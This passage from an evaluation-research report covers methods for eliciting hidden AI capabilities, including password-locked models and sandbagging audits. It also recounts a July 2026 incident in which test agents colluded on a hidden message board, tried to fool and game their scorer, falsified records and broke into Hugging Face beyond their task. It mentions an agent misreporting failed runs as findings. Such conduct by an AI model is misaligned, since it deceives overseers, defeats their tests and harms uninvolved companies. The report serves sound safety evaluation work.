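| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Extra attempts with Meta's prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to only 0.20, so most of its improvement came from the tools and the room to reason. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited from them. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved with a simpler change. When the researchers added a sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it, its score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

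The gains were smaller in another part of the benchmark, where the model had to crash a program by corrupting its memory. On a corrected version of those tasks, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.26 to 0.32 with one attempt and from 0.32 to 0.55 with 20. Glazunov and Brand also warned that isolated puzzles leave out much of real security research, which consists largely of finding where to look in a big system. About four months later, Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine (Google Project Zero, 2024).

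METR (2024) found a much smaller effect from tools. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks for agents. OpenAI's further training of the initial model raised the success rate from about 5% to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and had the agent generate eight actions at each step and take the one that a trained model rated highest. Together, these changes added 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

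METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once it has been competently trained to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it tested ordinary tasks, which OpenAI had probably worked on more than dangerous ones.

The two results are compatible. The model in Meta's test lacked something basic, so supplying it made a huge difference, while METR started from a reasonable set-up. A reader can tell which situation applies only if the testers describe what they did. Without that description, a statement about a model's capabilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration", according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

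### Larger computing budgets

A test can also underestimate a model by stopping it too early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The models could submit answers repeatedly, up to a very high limit. In half the runs, they received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

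| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
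| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains in software are unsurprising, since testers already use large budgets there and the researchers less than doubled them. But HealthBench scores barely moved even after a 600-fold increase in budget. The gains on FrontierMath varied widely between models and came from only 12 problems.

The larger budget also helped more when models got feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they weren't. An agent breaking into a computer usually gets such feedback, but one planning a laboratory experiment may wait weeks for it. A run also counted as successful if any of its answers was correct, so someone without the answer key would still have to pick out the right one.

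Newer models generally made better use of the extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. Tests with a fixed token budget can therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained little beyond 5 million tokens, which is useful evidence about that model but doesn't justify using the same budget for a successor.

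When scores stop rising, testers have some evidence that more tokens won't help under the same set-up. McFadyen and colleagues caution that different tools or another way of dividing the budget might still produce gains. They deliberately used simple methods and regard their results as a lower bound on what extra computing can bring out.

### METR's guidelines and the safety margin

Testers can't try every improvement, so METR asks them in its elicitation guidelines to estimate what moderate further effort would achieve. They first train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold they have. They then improve the agent on practice tasks, keeping the final test separate, and sort the agent's failures into three kinds.

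| Kind of failure | Example | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to underlying ability | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, then accept any such failures in the final test |
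| Trade-off: a fix for one task might cause trouble on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Correct it in the final test, or fix it on the practice tasks and accept what remains |

By this standard, many of GPT-4 Turbo's failures on CyberSecEval 2 were spurious, because the test gave it no chance to reason. A trial with novices also counts spurious failures as real ones. If the model fails because a participant worded a question badly, nobody corrects the question and repeats the eight-week trial.

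The testers may stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and either all the other major kinds of failure or the five most important. They also check whether the agent often fails easy tasks, which means it probably needs better elicitation, and whether it does much better on the practice tasks than on the final test, which means it may have adapted too closely to the practice tasks.

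Finally, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically. METR doesn't ask them to rule out ways they haven't thought of, and it accepts that if another team tried 100 different strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week. This standard is reasonable for a test with a deadline, but it doesn't cover the untried set-ups that make an upper bound hard to set. METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

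The testers allow for further improvement by adding a safety margin to the score. Suppose a model scores 2.5 under the example protocol from METR (2024). Its time horizon is then:

H = 4^2.5 / 60 = 32/60 hours, or 32 minutes

This is comfortably below METR's one-hour limit. If the testers think that better elicitation could add half a level, they use 3 instead:

H = 4^3 / 60 = 64/60 hours, or 64 minutes

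The model is now over the limit. Every half level doubles the horizon, so with this margin a model has to score below 30 minutes to pass.

Choosing the margin is difficult. The gain of 8 percentage points in METR's experiment with tools gives a rough idea of its size. Because the score adds up success rates at seven levels, the same gain at each level would add 0.56 to it. The increase would be smaller for an agent that already completes all the easiest tasks. But a margin based on METR's result would have been far too small for the buffer-overflow test, where GPT-4 Turbo gained more than 60 percentage points on a single attempt.

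### Models trained to hide a skill

To check whether elicitation works, researchers need a model whose full ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by hiding a skill. They trained a model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password, using the model's score with the password as the benchmark for full recovery.

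In programming and mathematics, where answers are long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer contains so little information. Training on one subject also helped with others. A model with hidden skill in both programming and mathematics regained nearly all its mathematical ability after training on programming alone.

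The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When a weaker model produced them, the locked model did better than that model but often stayed far below its own full ability, however many it was given. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model when it tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills, which weakens any conclusions from those tests.

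The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise a correct answer. It recovered most of the skill if the locked model already got some answers right. The weakest models almost never solved hard mathematics problems, so the training had few correct answers to reinforce.

These models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides a skill without being deliberately trained to, because the researchers had given them a simple rule for when to hide the skill and had recently trained them to do the task well. In a toy experiment, small models that had learned the lock from the start of training did eventually unlock, but they needed two to four times as many demonstrations. The experiments also cover only skills that the right prompt would have revealed, so they don't measure what new tools could add.

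METR's guidelines suggest using a password-locked model to check a whole evaluation. If the testers' elicitation is good enough, the lock should not change the final score.

### Sandbagging and recognising tests

A model is *sandbagging* if it deliberately underperforms on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied whether testers can detect this. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify them. The second team first spent 160 hours without permission to train the models, and judged only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. After another 80 hours with permission to train the models, it judged two of the five correctly.

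The testers were much better at undoing sandbagging than at spotting it. Training on one correct demonstration from the same test restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It also raised some honest models' scores by around 10 points, so the testers couldn't treat a rise as proof of sandbagging. But a tester who wants an upper bound can train every model this way and use the higher score, without needing to know which models were holding back.

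The success had limits that matter for agents. One model held back only on a test that required using tools, and the testers ran out of time to prepare training for that test. The researchers later confirmed that a demonstration would have worked. Training on other tests did not reveal what this model was hiding, the difficulty Redwood described with its example of collusion. Taylor and colleagues built both sandbaggers from the same original model and used tests with clear right answers, so the method may be less reliable with other models or on tests without clear right answers.

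Later experiments found fine-tuning less dependable. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) began with models they had instructed to underperform. Fine-tuning on a few correct answers raised one of these, a Mistral model, from about 24% to 68% on a broad knowledge test. Fine-tuning was much less effective on two Mistral models trained with a password lock.

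| Method | First locked model | Second locked model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model | 28% | 18% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt, with no training | 58% | 51% |
| Training only selected internal components | 52% | 52% |

In the last method, the researchers compared the model's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it underperformed. They then trained the components whose connections had weakened most. This gave much steadier results than ordinary fine-tuning, which varied widely from run to run. But on the first model, including examples in the prompt worked better than either kind of training.

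These results are compatible with those of 2024, because recovering a hidden skill depends on how thoroughly it was hidden as well as on the method. But they show that one failed round of fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, so testers should try several methods and keep the best score.

Reinforcement learning can also fail to bring out a model's skills. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back on biosecurity and AI research tasks. These models resisted reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on worked examples quickly recovered their skills.

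In all these experiments, people created the underperformance. There is less evidence about models that start sandbagging by themselves. Niyigaba and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which models deliberately underperformed in contrived situations without being told to, and Jang and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can recognise when someone is testing them. But testers can't work out how much to add to a score from counts of such cases, like Hobbhahn's.

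### Skills that people can't demonstrate

Fine-tuning on demonstrations works only if someone can supply good ones. Barnett and Thiergart made this point about undiscovered software flaws. A model may still improve when its teacher is less able than it is, but testers of a real model have no password they could use to unlock its full ability and measure how much is missing.

In the talk *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, Roger (2025), one of the researchers behind the password-locked models, adds that training a model to copy human solutions could keep it from performing at its best, even on tasks people can do. The model's most effective way of reasoning may look nothing like a person's written solution.

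If testers can recognise a good answer but can't produce one, they can train the model with reinforcement learning, but this works only if the model occasionally succeeds. Suppose it finds a new kind of attack once in a million attempts, and the testers can run only 100,000. They have about a 10% chance of seeing even one success. Most likely, training would have no success to reward and the score would stay at zero, even if the model could use the attack reliably once it had found it.

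Roger doubts that password-locked models represent this situation well. Researchers had trained them to answer correctly when they saw the password, so the models already had the skill. A more capable model might combine several general abilities into a solution that appears nowhere in its training. Roger suggests an experiment closer to this case, which he had not yet run. Researchers would take a model that is good at both mathematics and Welsh, train it to do badly at mathematics in Welsh, and then see whether they could restore its ability to combine the two.

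Astra found browser flaws that no one had reported. If it had missed them, OpenAI's testers could not have written demonstrations of those particular flaws to train it on, because they would not have known the flaws existed.

### The testers' advantage over users

For misuse, testers only have to get more out of the model than its users will, and access to fine-tuning and a version that doesn't refuse requests gives them an advantage. This advantage seemed large in the auditing game. Prompting didn't reliably bring out the hidden skills, and it raised some honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'. When testers could train the model on the right task, one demonstration was enough. If testers fail with both prompting and fine-tuning, a user who can only write prompts will probably fail too.

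Users, however, have more time than testers and can use tools that appear after the test. Roger thinks finding out how capable people could make a model is much harder than stopping it from sandbagging, because testers have to build the best tools, prompts and training themselves. He considers this difficult even for models below human ability.

The advantage is smaller if a model acting alone might be holding back during tests. Testers then have to rely mainly on training the model, which works best on skills that people can already demonstrate.

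If a model's weights are openly released or stolen, testers lose most of their advantage over users. Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that a determined state could steal a leading model's weights. They add that skilled attackers may not bother while they can do the work better themselves, but this changes once a model gives them new abilities or makes attacks much cheaper.

Outsiders can make an open-weight model considerably more capable by fine-tuning it. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models and closed between 25% and 39% of the gap to a stronger model on chemical-weapons tasks. Testing only the original models would have missed this gain. In its protocol, METR tells developers to account for later fine-tuning before they release a model's weights. Developers can try the methods that exist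 at the time, but their safety margin also has to cover methods not yet invented.

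## What agents have done outside the tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and nobody had told the agents to attack it. This is probably the best-documented case of agents choosing their own approach, because OpenAI published a technical account and let outside investigators read the agents' messages and reasoning.

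### The Hugging Face incident

On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a piece of secret text, called a flag. An internal research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol took a smaller part. The internal model was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist and to work with other agents. Both models ran without the filters that customers' versions have, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability.

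Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because no attack could use the flaw in the required way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared service that supplied software packages and began leaving messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

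Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not submit it because they expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by cheating. The published benchmark includes such a check, but METR understands that OpenAI's version did not run it, so submitting the flag would have worked. The agents instead spent days on ways to fool the scorer, such as replacing the target program with an easier one or falsifying their own records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

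The attack grew out of this work. Agents hoped to find records at Hugging Face of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. They exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines. About 700 agents took part. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Stealing answers seems to have mattered less, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

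### What earlier tests had found

On 9 July, while the agents were exchanging messages, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity but below Critical. In tests on widely used, well-protected software, Sol spent several days on research and found promising flaws, but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI thought Sol lacked judgement about which leads deserved more effort, and counted the failure as evidence against a Critical rating.

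Outside testers also found limits. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges that the security firm Irregular set on current software and hardware, but none of the nine hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* points out that each success still meant compromising a commonly used system, under controlled conditions. At AISI, Sol completed the simulated attack "The Last Ones" in seven of ten attempts, but never finished a similarly difficult cyber range with more security. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks if someone gave it access and told it to.

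| Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol before release | Agents of both models in July |
|---|---|
| No end-to-end attack on a well-protected target | Administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems |
| Weak at orchestrating an attack | Hundreds of agents divided up one attack, with some duplication and conflict |
| Exceeded the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, but at low absolute rates | Of 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90% joined the attack |

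The comparison is partly unfair to the tests, because the internal model was responsible for the main break-in. One Sol agent reproduced an attack that another agent had found and ran code on a different Hugging Face server, but the systems blocked its attempts to get further. This is roughly what one would expect from the system card.

There seems to be no published capability test of the internal model. OpenAI was running ExploitGym partly to measure that model's abilities, so the incident happened during testing that might have led to an upper bound on them. A company that tests models only before releasing them can miss the risk from a model it never plans to release.

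A broader assessment had come closer to predicting the July attack. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study agents used inside the companies. METR considered the models' capabilities and alignment, as well as the companies' monitoring. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people's knowledge. METR did not predict the attack, however, and one of the investigators later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it came as a surprise.

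### Task, number or motive

Most of the skills the agents used in July were already on the test lists, which covered finding flaws, turning them into attacks and moving through a network, but the lists did not include the route the agents took. OpenAI's hardest test involved finding serious flaws in well-protected software in standard configurations. At Hugging Face, the agents combined exposed credentials, flaws in several services and a shared system that did not keep agents apart. OpenAI now warns that agents can combine weaknesses into attack paths that may not be apparent when someone assesses each weakness separately.

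The scoring would have missed the route too, because ExploitGym records whether an agent captured its flag. An agent given an impossible task could help break into another company and still be scored as a failure.

The number of agents was probably a more important omission. ExploitGym scored each agent on its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated. METR judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn something the others could use. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

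A made-up example shows how much sharing can matter. Suppose an attack has four steps, and each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of completing any one of them. If every agent works alone and tries each step once, the chance that at least one finishes is about

700 × 0.01^4 = 0.0007%

If one agent's success at a step lets all the others move on to the next, the chance that the group finishes is

(1 − 0.99^700)^4 = 99.6%

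A test of single agents would give the same score in both cases. The second figure is too high for real agents, since copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places. METR also cautions that it is hard to tell how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied. But a developer that wants a limit on what many agents could do together has to test them together or prevent them from communicating.

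The motive was also missing, although a capability test normally supplies one by telling the model what to do. Threat models usually start with somebody who wants to cause harm, and a typical one would not have included an agent that attacks a company to find out how its own test is marked. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the research to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

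OpenAI tested separately for unwanted behaviour and found low rates in Sol. Low rates are less reassuring with tens of thousands of agents, especially if one agent's discovery can draw in hundreds of others. The internal model may also have learned some of this behaviour, because OpenAI trained it while agents already had an unintended message board and access to the internet.

A limit on capability is invalid if the tests leave out routes a model could take or teamwork between agents, but not if they leave out a motive, since the limit is supposed to hold whatever the model is trying to do.

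### Agents in ordinary work

Other evidence suggests that tests make models look more capable than they are. In METR's 2025 developer trial, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI tools allowed on about half, chosen at random. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to make them faster. Newer data in METR (2026), published in February, suggested a speed-up, but its size was hard to measure because some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. Both studies measured people using AI, so they provide little evidence about what an agent could do alone.

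Trials in which an agent runs a business are more relevant to the question. In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model manage a small shop in its office, and the shop lost money. As with the vending-machine errors that METR cited, the model failed at work that had no single right answer and offered many chances to make a costly mistake.

The research group Epoch AI tests agents on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six leading models by the criteria they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average, but staff would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one case, Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a small token budget that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these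 failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Newer models did not change the overall result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

Agents fail every task partly because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch removes tasks once agents master them, the remaining ones will always make agents look unready.

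An AI agent can do poor office work and still succeed at a break-in. An employee has to hand in one piece of work that meets nearly every requirement, and a reader may need to study it closely to find the flaws. An attacker can try many times, needs only one attempt to work, and can usually tell at once whether it did. In July, agents crashed their own runs, duplicated one another's work and spent days relying on a false assumption about the scorer. They still got into Hugging Face, though Epoch would presumably have rejected work of that quality.

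Results like Epoch's therefore give more reason to doubt that an agent could run a research programme than to doubt that a large group of agents could cause harm.

### Measuring effects inside a company

Evaluators can judge how capable AI models are at AI research without listing the tasks that research requires. If models are doing much of the work, the company developing them should be improving them faster. METR looked for this speedup at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

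Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

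Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration in progress. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase is due to AI, then the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, which means AI multiplies the speed of progress by about 1.7.

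This approach avoids some of the weaknesses of task lists. Nobody has to guess which route the models will take, and the company already has a strong commercial reason to get the best performance from them. But the result describes people and AI working together, so it can't show what an agent would do alone. It also describes the past, and a new model can be much more capable before any effect on research appears. The improvement itself is measured mostly on benchmarks of well-specified tasks, so METR can't be sure that models have improved as quickly at messier work.

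Outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR's access allowed it to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's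 early-warning threshold, and even with evidence from inside the company, it could not confirm that they had not.

### Incidents as evidence

An incident sets a lower bound on what agents can do, whatever earlier tests found. The July attack showed that OpenAI's agents could break into part of a real company's systems without human direction. The bound applies to a large group of agents that could share discoveries, had a big computing budget and ran with reduced safeguards, so it does not establish that one agent could do the same. OpenAI says that the guardrails it uses for customers would have detected the activity as unsafe. The attack also does not show whether agents could carry out laboratory work.

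Agents' failure to do something during an incident does not set an upper bound on what they could do, just as a failed test does not. By 13 July, METR had seen no sign that the agents could erase past entries from their records. But the agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after that date, and METR could not rule out that they later managed to erase entries. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service.

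The public learns only about incidents that someone notices, understands and discloses. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in May. In late June, a monitoring alert led staff to similar activity, but they decided there was no need to stop the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and four days later OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents. A less noticeable incident, confined to one company's systems, might never have become public.

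Investigators also depend on companies to invite them in. METR writes that it was conscious of the risk of discouraging such invitations, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI was very forthcoming. However, the agreed scope excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse. METR has called for independent inquiries into such questions. The Decoder reports that these inquiries could take weeks or months.

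Even after a full inquiry into one incident, researchers could not tell how often such incidents happen without knowing how many agents ran in similar conditions and caused no trouble. The July figures allow a partial estimate. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then at most about 6% of the agents joined the message board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. But most agents may never have found the board, and those that did influenced one another, so 700 agents joining the attack was closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

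The number of comparable runs across the industry is unknown. A rise in reported incidents could mean that agents are behaving worse, that companies are running more of them, or that companies are disclosing more. Developers could help separate these explanations by publishing how many agent runs they monitored, under what conditions, and how thoroughly they looked for incidents.
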